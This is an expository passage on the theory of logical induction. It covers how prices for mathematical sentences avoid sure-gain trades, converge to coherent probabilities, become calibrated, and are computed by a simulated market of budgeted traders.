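A price list for k sentences is a point p in k-dimensional space. The infinitely many worlds produce at most 2<sup>k</sup> patterns of truth values on these sentences. Each plausible pattern is also a point, w, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The weighted averages of these points fill a shape C. In the example, C is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

Let x be a portfolio. Its gain in world w is the dot product x · (w − p), since the gain on each share is its truth value minus its price.

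Suppose first that p lies in C, so that p is a weighted average of the plausible worlds. Averaging the portfolio's gains with the same weights gives x · (p − p) = 0. The gains therefore cannot all be positive, so in at least one plausible world the portfolio gains nothing or loses money.

Now suppose that p lies outside C. Let c be the point of C closest to p, and choose the portfolio x = c − p. For any plausible world w, the straight line from c to w stays inside C. A point a fraction t of the way along it has a squared distance from p of

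x · x + 2t x · (w − c) + t² (w − c) · (w − c).

If x · (w − c) were negative, a small enough t would make this less than x · x, and the line would contain a point closer to p than c is. So x · (w − c) is at least 0. The portfolio's gain is therefore

x · (w − p) = x · (w − c) + x · x ≥ x · x > 0.

The trade gains in every plausible world. Geometrically, p lies on one side of the plane through c perpendicular to x, and no part of C lies on that side. This plane is a separating hyperplane, and the direction of x specifies what to buy and sell.

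In the example with prices 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the closest point of the triangle is about (0.533, 0.433, 0.967). Subtracting the prices from it gives the portfolio (−1/15, −1/15, 1/15). Multiplying this by 15 gives the trade already described, which sells one share each of A and B and buys one of "A or B".

Dragonevskiy proves a sharper result by using a minimax theorem instead of a hyperplane. If a trader's purchases and sales together are limited to one share, the largest gain she can guarantee equals the distance from the prices to the nearest weighted average, where distance means the largest change that any single price needs. The trader in the example made 20 cents on three shares, or 6⅔ cents per share, and moving each of the three prices by 6⅔ cents is enough to remove the sure gain.

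Finding such errors can be hard. Dragonevskiy cites earlier work showing that it is NP-complete to determine whether a set of prices is free of sure gains, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Checking small groups of related sentences is quick, but prices can pass every check on two sentences and fail on three. For example, A might cost 50 cents, B 40 cents and "A or B" 70 cents, where A and B can't both be true. No pair of these sentences offers a sure gain, but buying "A or B" and selling both A and B gains 20 cents.

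### Neither definition requires coherence

The prices 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 can appear in a pricing or in a belief state, even after the process has published "not both A and B". Both definitions require only rational numbers between 0 and 1 and a program that computes them. Neither rules out being open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Philosophers disagree about whether being open to one is irrational.

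A trader can always make a sure gain against a belief state. The language contains infinitely many tautologies, such as "A or not A" and its longer variants, and a belief state assigns 0 to all but finitely many of them. Anyone who can write down a tautology priced at 0 can buy a share of it for nothing, and that share is worth $1 in every world that respects the connectives.

On any given day, a pricing can prevent every portfolio from guaranteeing a gain. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each atomic sentence is true, and price every sentence at the probability that it is true given today's published theorems. A program can compute any one of these prices from a finite truth table for the sentence and those theorems. The prices come from a probability distribution over today's plausible worlds, so no portfolio guarantees a gain. Finite support doesn't prevent prices from satisfying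 the logical induction criterion, but it does prevent them from being perfectly consistent with one another on a single day.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel proved that even a pricing cannot be coherent with respect to everything Peano arithmetic can prove. A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit.

A trader can sometimes exploit prices even if they offer no sure gain on any single day. Suppose a language has atomic sentences A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>3</sub> and so on, and a deductive process publishes A<sub>n</sub> on day 2<sup>n</sup> and nothing else. The coin-toss method prices each atomic sentence at 50 cents until the process publishes it. A trader buys A<sub>1</sub> on day 1. It is proved on day 2, when she buys A<sub>2</sub>. That is proved on day 4, when she buys A<sub>4</sub>, and she continues in this way. She never has more than 50 cents at risk and gains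 50 cents from every purchase, so her total gains grow without limit.

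## What justifies reading the prices as probabilities?

Garrabrant and colleagues justify reading the prices as credences by how the prices behave in the long run. They prove that every price in a logical inductor converges to a limit, and that these limits obey the laws of probability exactly. Both proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market in which the result failed.

### Every price settles

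P<sub>∞</sub>(A) denotes the limit of the prices P<sub>1</sub>(A), P<sub>2</sub>(A), P<sub>3</sub>(A) and so on. If the price of A had no limit, there would be a value p and a margin e such that the price was below p − e on infinitely many days and above p + e on infinitely many others. The cautious trader described earlier, who profits from swings with one share at a time, would exploit such a market. If p is 50 cents and e is 10 cents, she buys below 40 cents and sells above 60, without needing to predict the swings.

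This sketch breaks the continuity rule, because she jumps from buying nothing at 40 cents to buying a whole share at any price just below that. Her orders also have to include her limit of one share, in case the price stays low for a hundred days.

In the full proof, the trader's buying strength rises in a straight line from 0 when the price is 45 cents to 1 at 40 and below. Her selling strength rises the same way from 55 to 60 cents. She multiplies her buying strength by the part of a share she still lacks, and her selling strength by the part she owns, so her holding always stays between zero and one share. For example, if she owns nothing and the price is 42 cents, her buying strength is 0.6 and she buys 0.6 of a share. If the price is 42 cents again the next day, she buys 0.6 of the missing 0.4, which brings her to 0.84.

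She makes every purchase at least 5 cents below the middle value of 50 cents and every sale at least 5 cents above it. Her cash is therefore at least

−p + (e/2) × (the total number of shares she has ever bought or sold).

Since the price keeps passing 40 and 60 cents, her holding keeps rising to one share and falling back to zero. The number of shares she trades therefore grows without limit, and so does her cash. Any share she still holds is worth at least zero, so her wealth grows without limit in every world, including the inconsistent ones. This argument doesn't depend on the deductive process, so a price has to settle even if the process never publishes anything relevant to the sentence.

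### From settled prices to a probability measure

Gaifman showed in 1964 that a valuation is coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. If the theory proves A, then A gets 1.
2. If the theory refutes A, then A gets 0.
3. If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then "A or B" gets the sum of what A and B get.

Suppose the theory proves A but the price of A settles at 90 cents. From some day on, the price stays below 95 cents and A follows by Boolean logic from the published theorems. A trader who buys one share a day from then on gains at least 5 cents a day in every plausible world. If the theory refutes A and the price settles above zero, the trader sells one share a day instead.

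For the third condition, suppose that A and B exclude each other and settle at 30 and 40 cents, while "A or B" settles at 60. Once the exclusion is on record, a trader can earn about 10 cents a day by buying "A or B" and selling both A and B, the same trade used earlier against inconsistent price lists. If "A or B" settles at 80 cents, the trader sells it and buys both A and B.

In the informal version, these traders wait until the prices have nearly converged. No trader could do this, because no finite run of prices shows that they won't move again. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the starting day into the trader's program as a fixed number. After that day, the trader places the same order whatever the prices are, so the order is trivially a continuous function of the prices. Nobody has to know the right number, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every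 efficiently computable trader, including those nobody could identify.

Gaifman's result turns the limit prices into a probability measure on consistent worlds. A sentence's limit price is the probability of the set of worlds in which it is true. For finitely many sentences, this means assigning weights to the rows of a truth table. Infinitely many sentences cause no extra difficulty because of compactness. If the set of worlds for one sentence splits into separate pieces that also correspond to sentences, only finitely many of those pieces contain any worlds.

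If the theory proves that A implies B, then P<sub>∞</sub>(A) ≤ P<sub>∞</sub>(B). This is the law that caused the trouble with logical omniscience, and it holds here because A and "not B" exclude each other. P<sub>∞</sub>(A) + P<sub>∞</sub>(not B) is therefore the limit price of the single sentence "A or not B", which cannot exceed 1. Since P<sub>∞</sub>(not B) is 1 − P<sub>∞</sub>(B), P<sub>∞</sub>(A) cannot exceed P<sub>∞</sub>(B).

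Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that this justifies interpreting the prices as probabilities. As it stands, the argument is too weak, because it covers only prices in the limit, when the reasoning that removes logical uncertainty is over. Yuan points out that a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic expresses uncertainty about which model of the axioms (which structure that satisfies them) is the true system of natural numbers. All the models agree on the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, so the limit price of any claim about that digit is 0 or 1, never the 1/10 that is reasonable for a particular value before the digit is computed.

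### The trouble with waiting for the limit

Prices can be coherent in the limit and still be absurd today. A reasoner could be certain that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7, be equally certain that it outputs 1, and correct these beliefs only when the program halts. If she treated every question this way, her beliefs would still be coherent in the limit.

The logical induction criterion is much stricter than limit coherence, but it too allows bad prices on any single day. As we saw, every price could be set to zero on day 23 without violating the criterion. Conditional probabilities calculated from a single day's prices can even exceed 100%. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by that of B. If the prices on day 17 don't yet reflect the meaning of "and", "A and B" might be priced at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would give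 A a probability of 1,200% given B. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this "doesn't exactly induce confidence".

Theorems about logical inductors can limit how often prices are wrong, but none can guarantee that the prices on a particular day are accurate. A typical result describes P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>), the price on day n of the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>3</sub>, … The market assigns the values p<sub>n</sub> to the sequence "in a timely manner" if, for every positive margin, there is a day N after which P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) is always within that margin of p<sub>n</sub>.

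### Theorems and logical relations

The example of the slow program illustrated provability induction. If every A<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) tends to 1, and if the theory refutes every A<sub>n</sub>, the price tends to 0. To see why theorems behave this way, suppose that P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) falls below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader waits for such a day, buys a share, waits until the sentence is true in every plausible world, and then looks for the next cheap one. She never risks more than a dollar and gains at least 10 cents each time. The full proof again replaces her sudden decisions with gradual ones.

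Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is less restrictive than it may seem. The even-numbered sentences of an efficiently computable sequence also form such a sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so the market learns at least two sentences a day. The same reasoning covers sentence n<sup>2</sup> or 10n<sup>3</sup> + 3 on day n. Also, if the limit prices of a sequence follow an efficiently computable pattern, the price of A<sub>n</sub> stays close to that pattern on day n and every later day, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

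Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that foreseeable price rises happen early. Suppose that, for every large enough n, the nth sentence in the sequence will cost at least 30 cents on day n or later. Then its price on day n is already at least 30 cents, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Otherwise a trader could buy on day n and resell later at a profit.

Provability induction does not apply to a sequence that mixes true and false sentences. If the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the theorem covers the sentence "it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" but not "it outputs 0 on input n", which is true only for some inputs. A second theorem constrains the prices of the three sentences that each name one output. If, for each n, the theory proves that exactly one of k sentences is true, the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

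Suppose the three outcomes cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, because exactly one outcome is right. She makes 20 cents without knowing which one it is. If such gaps kept recurring, she could repeat the trade without limit, each time waiting until she owed the same amount in every plausible world. The logical induction criterion forbids this, so it rules out the reasoner who is certain of two incompatible outputs, provided the reasoner makes that mistake about infinitely many inputs.

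Affine coherence extends the result to every linear relation that a fast program can list. Let C<sub>n</sub> be a combination such as "A<sub>n</sub> + B<sub>n</sub> − 1", whose coefficients stay within some fixed bound and may depend continuously on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

lim inf (lowest value of C<sub>n</sub> in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P<sub>∞</sub>(C<sub>n</sub>) ≤ lim inf P<sub>n</sub>(C<sub>n</sub>),

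where the lim inf of a sequence is the lowest value to which it keeps returning, however far out one looks. A matching result gives upper bounds. So if C<sub>n</sub> is at least zero in every consistent world, its value at the prices of day n can be negative only by an amount that vanishes.

Because of the middle term, a linear relation that the limit prices satisfy carries over to the prices on day n, even when some consistent worlds violate it. Limit coherence therefore constrains prices on finite days, but only through sequences, and only for relations that someone could write down efficiently.

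"Logical Induction" gives the example of groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. Over time, the market's prices for each group come to add up to about $3. As evidence arrives, a sentence's price may fall because it is refuted, or rise because something likely to be true implies it, but the total hardly changes. The three true sentences won't necessarily have the highest prices.

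Affine coherence only partly rules out conditional probabilities like the 1,200%. B is true whenever "A and B" is true, so B is always worth at least as much as "A and B". In any efficiently computable sequence of such pairs, "A and B" can therefore be priced 11 cents above B only finitely often. But the theorem limits the difference between the two prices, not their ratio. Prices of 0.12 cents for "A and B" and 0.01 cents for B also give 1,200%, though they differ by only 0.11 cents. If both prices shrink towards zero along the sequence, the ratio can stay at 12 forever without violating affine coherence.

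### Do the numbers match the facts?

Prices can be consistent with every logical relation and still be poor guides to what is true. A good forecaster should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims she calls 80% likely turn out to be true. Calibration is hard to test for logical sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences called "clusters". All the sentences in one cluster are true or false together, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. The first cluster has one sentence, the second has ten, the third a hundred, and so on. The digits' positions are given by the Ackermann function, so nobody can work them out in time, and a sensible reasoner gives each sentence a probability of 50%. But the third cluster supplies 100 of the first 111 sentences, and in general the newest cluster makes up just over 90% of the sentences so far. At the end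 of each cluster, either more than 90% of the sentences she gave 50% have been true or fewer than 10% have. Her record looks terrible even though she has made no avoidable mistake.

The calibration theorem relates prices to how often sentences turn out to be true. It applies to a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that the theory eventually settles. When the day's sentence is priced between 79 and 81 cents on infinitely many days, and the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a value between 79% and 81%. If the proportion never converges, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The boundaries of the price range have to be slightly blurred so that a trader can use them.

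A reasoner can be well calibrated while ignoring some of what she knows. Suppose half of her sentences are certain to be true, the other half are true 60% of the time, and she can tell the halves apart. If she gives every sentence 80%, she is perfectly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, unbiasedness. It covers any rule for selecting sentences that runs in polynomial time, depends continuously on the prices, and selects infinitely many sentences. The average difference between price and truth value on the selected sentences comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. If such a rule selects the certain half, this reasoner's average error stays at 20 percentage points, so a logical inductor cannot price sentences as she does.

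The average error converges to zero if the selection leaves enough time for feedback, meaning that a fast program can find out whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up. In the clusters, such a selection could take one sentence and then skip ahead until there has been enough time to compute its digit. The paper concedes that on most other selections from the clusters, the prices "might be pure guesswork".

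### Ten percent for a digit of π

The result is more definite for sequences that no fast method can predict. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every permitted selection rule, the proportion of selected sentences that are true tends to p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) then also tends to p.

This only works if the selection rules can depend on the prices. Let A<sub>n</sub> be the sentence that the digit of π at the nth Ackermann position is a 7, and suppose that it often costs less than 9 cents on day n. One permitted rule selects those days, with a gradual cutoff. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%, then 10% of the selected sentences are also true. A trader who buys on those days gains at least a cent per share on average, and she can limit the number of unsettled shares she holds. The market can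 therefore avoid exploitation only if such days eventually stop occurring.

The 10% depends on the assumption that the digits of π are pseudorandom. Most mathematicians would accept this assumption, but it is unproved. The clusters need a broader definition of pseudorandomness, because the proportion of true sentences there never converges. This definition considers only patient selection rules, which give limited total weight to the sentences that appear between a given sentence and the time when someone could settle it. If the digits are hard to predict, the prices in the clusters then tend to 50%.

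Limit coherence doesn't justify the prices before the limit, which look most like ordinary degrees of belief. A sentence about a digit may cost about 10 cents for a long time, but its limit price is $0 or $1. The 10-cent price is justified because nobody with limited time could do better by betting against it.

An example from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, shows how much the two kinds of support can differ. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. Let the sentence A<sub>n</sub> state that its own price on day n in the first market is below 50 cents. The first market prices such sentences near 50 cents, because a price clearly below that would make the sentence true and worth buying, and a price clearly above it would make the sentence false and worth selling. The second market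 must also resist slower, more powerful traders, who have time to compute the first market's prices, so it prices A<sub>n</sub> near $1 if true and near $0 if false.

If we average the two markets, a true A<sub>n</sub> costs about 75 cents and a false one about 25 cents. Anyone can tell from the price which sentences are true, buy those at 75, sell the others at 25, and make about 25 cents each time. All the sentences priced at 75% are true, which is exactly the kind of error that the calibration theorem excludes. Yet the average of two probability measures is a probability measure, so the averaged market is coherent in the limit even though its estimates on the day remain badly wrong forever.

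### Conditional prices

People often revise mathematical opinions by conditioning. In the discussion below Yuan's essay, David Corfield imagines someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend mentions that at height zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test, and Corfield supposes a 10% chance that the formula is wrong but passes anyway. The person's confidence should then rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

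On the market reading, a conditional probability is also a price. Let F be "the formula is correct" and R be "it gives the right area for the ring", and suppose "F and R" costs 50 cents and R costs 60. A trader who buys one share of "F and R" and sells five-sixths of a share of R pays nothing overall. If R is false, both shares are worthless and she breaks even. If R is true, she gains a sixth of a dollar when F is true and loses five-sixths when it is false. This is the same as buying a share of F for 83 cents, the conditional probability of F given R, in a bet that is called off if R is false.

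Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, but set it to 1 whenever the first price is at least as high as the second. This cap rules out the 1,200% by definition and also covers the case where B's price is 0. They then prove that the conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. The result extends to an infinite list of axioms, as long as the list is efficiently computable and the prices on day n are conditioned on the first n axioms. Conditioning in this way can turn a logical inductor that starts with no axioms into one for Peano arithmetic.

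For a fixed pair of sentences, the cap eventually stops mattering. Unless the theory refutes B, B's limit price is above zero, so the ratio tends to P<sub>∞</sub>(A and B) ÷ P<sub>∞</sub>(B), an ordinary conditional probability that cannot exceed 1. The ratio can therefore be 1,200% on only finitely many days. By the closure theorem, the conditional market has every property that logical inductors share, including provability induction and calibration.

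A logical inductor need not revise its prices by conditioning. When the deductive process publishes B, the new price of A can differ from yesterday's price of A given B. The market that conditions on B and the market that sees B published are both logical inductors for the same enlarged theory, but two such markets can disagree for any finite time. The theorem therefore shows that a logical inductor's conditional beliefs are well behaved, but not that it changes its beliefs by conditioning, as some Bayesians think one should.

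### How long does it take?

Like provability induction, the other results about daily prices set no date by which the prices become good, because their proofs rely on trading profits that can come arbitrarily slowly. A trader who buys one bargain, then waits a billion years for the proof that settles it before buying again, still makes unlimited gains in the end. The criterion rules out prices that allow this, but such slow profits constrain the prices of the next thousand days very little.

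Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general timetable is possible. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and any margin e, and return a day after which A always costs more than 1 − e if A is a theorem. One could then decide whether any given A is provable by running two searches side by side:

- The first search looks for a proof of A.
- The second looks for a margin e and a day after the promised date on which A still costs 1 − e or less.

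If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If A is not provable, its price settles below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together the searches would decide provability for a theory strong enough to represent all computable functions, which no program can do, so no such timetable exists.

Useful bounds may still be possible for particular kinds of sentence or particular algorithms. The criterion alone cannot supply them, because a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices are set to zero for the first billion days. *Logical Induction* predicts a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how fast they converge, and leaves measuring it as an open problem. Even the running time of the paper's own algorithm is undetermined until someone fixes the order in which it lists traders and fractions.

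The theorems justify reading the whole sequence of prices as the opinions of a reasoner who learns well, but trusting the price on any given day requires evidence about the specific algorithm and its record.

### Would the limit prices pass the test?

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, an Alignment Forum post by Diffractor, shows that an efficiently computable trader would exploit a market that posted the limit prices from day 1 and never changed them. This is a problem for the view that the limit is the ideal belief and each day's prices approximate it.

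Such a market would fail the definition anyway, because no program can compute the limit prices, since they are coherent and give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. But exploitation can be defined for uncomputable prices too, and the post's argument would apply even if someone could look the prices up.

An infinite sequence of sentences b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on, about which the theory proves nothing, can be arranged into a branching tree. The first level has the two sentences "b<sub>1</sub>" and "not b<sub>1</sub>", the second has the four combinations of b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>, and level m has 2<sup>m</sup> combinations, exactly one of which is true. Coherent prices at each level add up to $1, so at least one sentence on level m costs at most 1/2<sup>m</sup> dollars.

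Each day the trader sells whatever she bought the day before and spends up to $1 on the next sentence in the tree. Because prices never change, she always gets her money back, and her net worth never falls below −$1. When she reaches the cheapest sentence on level 20, she can buy at least 1,048,576 shares of it. That sentence is true in some plausible world, where she is more than a million dollars ahead. Her possible gain grows without limit at higher levels, so she exploits the market.

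The details are correct after small repairs. To keep her order continuous when a price is at or near zero, she can buy 2<sup>m</sup> ÷ max(1, 2<sup>m</sup>x) shares of a level-m sentence priced at x dollars, so the order never costs more than $1. The post also describes a tree for Peano arithmetic built from statements of consistency. A commenter pointed out that some of its branches are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one, and proposed using self-referential sentences instead. Any consistent theory of this kind has a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes, so one can add either that sentence or its negation, find a new undecided sentence for each of the two resulting theories, and repeat. Every branch is then consistent. The traders who enforce coherence already exploit constant prices that are not coherent.

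A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices change. A share bought today may be cheaper tomorrow, so the trader can't count on getting her dollar back, and her losses may grow without limit. Therefore, although each price converges, there is no day after which all the prices stay fixed.

The argument does not reveal a mistake in the limit prices. Every trade is worth exactly zero at the day's prices, so the trader's average net worth over the consistent worlds, weighted by their limit probabilities, is zero on every day. If a sentence on level 20 costs exactly 1/1,048,576 of a dollar and she spends $1 on it, she has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of gaining $1,048,575 and otherwise loses $1, which is a fair bet. The argument still works because the definition of exploitation counts the winning world however improbable it is.

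The post suggests two ways of weakening the definition. One is to require that the trader's gains be unlimited on a set of worlds with positive probability under some suitable measure. This is not enough on its own, because if each b<sub>i</sub> is priced like a fair coin toss, the trader holds the true sentence of every level on some day, whichever world is actual. Her net worth then keeps reaching new highs in every world, and no probability measure can assign zero to the set of all worlds.

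The other suggestion is to require that her net worth in some world tend to infinity, whereas in the tree example it is −$1 on most days, with ever higher peaks. The commenter sketched a different trader who would defeat this version. This trader looks for a sequence of sentences in which the conjunction of the first n costs at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars, and spends 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars on that conjunction. She gets at least one share each time and spends at most $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, her wealth grows forever. When a conjunction is too expensive, she sells it back at the unchanged price and tries another. The commenter did not work out how to make her orders continuous but expected this to be routine.

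No trader can exploit the limit prices if exploitation must meet both requirements, with the limit probabilities as the measure. The post doesn't prove this, but the argument is short. Suppose a trader is never more than $1 down, and her worth tends to infinity on worlds with a total probability of 10%. Then on some day she is more than $100 ahead on worlds with a total probability of at least 5%. Her average worth that day is at least 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $1 = $4.05. But her average worth is always zero, so there is no such trader. The same calculation works for any other bound and any other positive probability.

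This protection is too broad, because it extends to every coherent set of constant prices. Somebody could pick one consistent world at random and price every sentence at $1 if it is true there and $0 if it is false. She would be certain about questions that the theory never settles, with no reason for her answers. A trader who bet against her would win only in worlds to which she gives zero probability, so she would not count as exploitable. Under the original definition she would, because it also counts the trader's winnings in those worlds.

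Diffractor took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, since it restricts how prices approach the limit as well as where they end up. That restriction also lets the criterion constrain prices on finite days. Without it, a market could reach a coherent limit while giving bad estimates all the way there, as the averaged market does. The limit is therefore an ideal of coherence with every proof finished, and a poor model for someone still waiting for the proofs. A reasoner who announced the limit prices on day 1 would know every theorem of arithmetic and never offer anyone a sure gain, but she would still fail the criterion, which a reasoner who reached the same prices gradually could satisfy.

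## How are the prices set, and whose beliefs do they express?

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor with an algorithm that simulates a whole market. Each day it combines its traders into one large trader, then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The traders are programs inside the algorithm, and no real money changes hands. None of the algorithm's three subroutines (MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm) estimates how likely a sentence is to be true, so it is hard to say whose beliefs the prices express.

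### Prices that leave nothing to gain

MarketMaker fills the role of the imagined market maker who posts the prices. It takes one trader's strategy for the day and returns a price list. The strategy gives the quantities to buy or sell as functions of the prices, so MarketMaker can work out what the trader would order at any prices before returning a list.

Take a trial list V, and let T(A) be the number of shares of A that the trader would order at those prices, negative if she would sell. The price-adjustment map turns V into a new list by the rule

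new price of A = max(0, min(1, V(A) + T(A))).

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever she wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge is odd, but only the rule's fixed points matter, the price lists that it leaves unchanged. If the trader buys A at a fixed point, A must already cost $1, because otherwise the rule would raise its price, and a share of A is never worth more than $1. If she sells A, its price must already be $0, and a share is never worth less than that. So at a fixed point the trader makes no profit in any world, including the inconsistent ones.

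Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. It states that every continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, has at least one fixed point. If the strategy mentions k sentences, the possible price lists fill a k-dimensional cube, and the map is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. The argument fails for a trader who buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any price of 50 cents or more. The map then sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and the rest to $0, so it has no fixed point.

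Suppose the day's strategy combines two traders who deal in only one sentence, A. At a price of x dollars, the first orders 2(0.8 − x) shares and the second orders 0.5 − x.

| Price of A | First trader's order | Second trader's order | Total order | Price after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.9 | $1.00 |
| $0.60 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | $0.90 |
| $0.70 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | $0.70 |
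| $0.80 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | $0.50 |
| $0.90 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | $0.30 |

The price settles at 70 cents. The first trader buys 0.2 of a share at that price and the second sells 0.2, so MarketMaker ends the day holding nothing. If A is true, the first trader gains 6 cents and the second loses 6. If A is false, the first loses 14 cents and the second gains 14.

A third trader who buys one share whatever the price pushes the price to $1. At $1 the other two sell 0.9 of a share between them, and she still wants another 0.1. She cannot profit at that price, since a share is worth at most $1.

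Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find a fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to one. With the first two traders, a price that starts at 60 cents goes to 90, then 30, then 100, then 10, and then alternates between 100 and 10 forever. MarketMaker instead goes through all finite lists of rational prices one by one. Because the exact fixed point may be irrational, on day n it stops at the first list where the trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. At 69 cents, for example, the two traders together buy 0.03 of a share and gain 0.93 cents if A is true. That is within the limit for day 6 (about 1.56 cents) but over the limit for day 7 (about 0.78 cents).

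Each check is finite, because a world affects the result only through the truth values it gives to the sentences in the order. The search is still impractically slow. For twenty sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> possible price lists, and the search must check each list against about a million patterns of truth values.

The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than $1, so the trader's total gain stays below $1 in every world. MarketMaker can therefore stop any single trader from exploiting the market, including one whose strategies take far longer than polynomial time to write.

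### Keeping each trader within a budget

A logical inductor has to resist every efficient trader, but MarketMaker handles only one. If all the traders' orders were simply added together, one trader's gain of a dollar a day could be canceled by another's loss of a dollar a day. The combined trader would gain nothing, and MarketMaker would accept prices at which the first trader exploits the market. Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose.

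Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. The money she has left in a given world is b plus her net worth there. If today's order could lose more than this in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order to fit:

budgeted order = order × the smallest value, over today's plausible worlds W, of 1 ÷ max(1, today's loss in W ÷ money left in W).

Suppose her budget is $1, she is already down 60 cents in one plausible world, and today's order would lose another 80 cents there. She has 40 cents left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. With a budget of b dollars, Budgeter cancels all her later orders once her original trades have left her down b dollars or more in a world that was plausible at the time. A trader whose losses never reach b dollars trades exactly as before. Since an exploiting trader's losses are bounded, some budget is large enough to leave her trades unchanged.

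The deductive process affects the prices only through Budgeter. MarketMaker limits the trader's gains in every world, so it doesn't need information about which sentences have proofs. Budgeter needs the list of theorems to determine which worlds are still plausible.

To see how a proof moves a price, suppose that each day a buyer orders 1 − x shares of "1+1=2" at price x, and a seller sells x shares. Each has a budget of $1. Their orders match at 50 cents, so the buyer gets half a share from the seller each day. The buyer loses 25 cents a day in worlds where the sentence is false, and the seller loses 25 cents a day in worlds where it is true. On day 3 the deductive process publishes the sentence. The worlds in which the buyer was losing money are no longer plausible, so she can keep buying forever. By the end of day 4 the seller is down $1 in every plausible world. Budgeter cancels the seller's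 orders from day 5 on, which leaves only the buyer, and the price rises to $1.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm starts with a list of the efficient traders. No program can determine in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the number of steps the polynomial allows. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade that day. The list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

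The kth trader starts trading on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any given day. TradingFirm runs a copy of each active trader for every whole-dollar budget b from $1 up, multiplies that copy's orders by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, and adds the results. This sum has infinitely many terms, but it can be computed because there is a computable limit on how much a trader can lose in n days. All copies with budgets above that limit place the same order, and their weights add up to a simple fraction.

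The combined trader can lose at most $2 in any plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and its trades are weighted by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, so the total loss is at most the sum of b × 2<sup>−k−b</sup> over all k and b, which is 2.

The three parts now give the proof. Suppose that some efficient trader exploits the market.

1. She appears somewhere on the list, say in position k. Skipping her trades before day k changes her net worth by a bounded amount, so she still exploits the market.
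2. For some budget b, Budgeter leaves all her remaining trades unchanged.
3. In every plausible world, the combined trader's net worth is at least 2<sup>−k−b</sup> times hers, minus the $2 that the other copies might lose. Her net worth has no upper limit, so neither has the combined trader's.
4. MarketMaker sets each day's prices against the combined trader, whose gains therefore stay below $1 in every world. This contradicts step 3, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

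The same inequalities limit what each trader can win. The copy of trader k with budget b always gains less than 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. The limit doubles with each place down the list, so no single limit covers all traders.

The proof depends on MarketMaker reading the trader's instructions before it chooses the prices, and on the trader being unable to change those instructions afterwards. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) studies this advantage in a market where traders gain only from price changes. For any fixed trading program, Svozil constructs a price path that falls by a set percentage whenever the trader holds the asset and rises whenever she has sold it short. For example, a trader who holds one share, then shorts one, then stops might see prices of $100, $90 and $99,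 and lose $19. Conversely, if the price always moves, a trader who has the program that generates the prices can compute the next move and profit every time.

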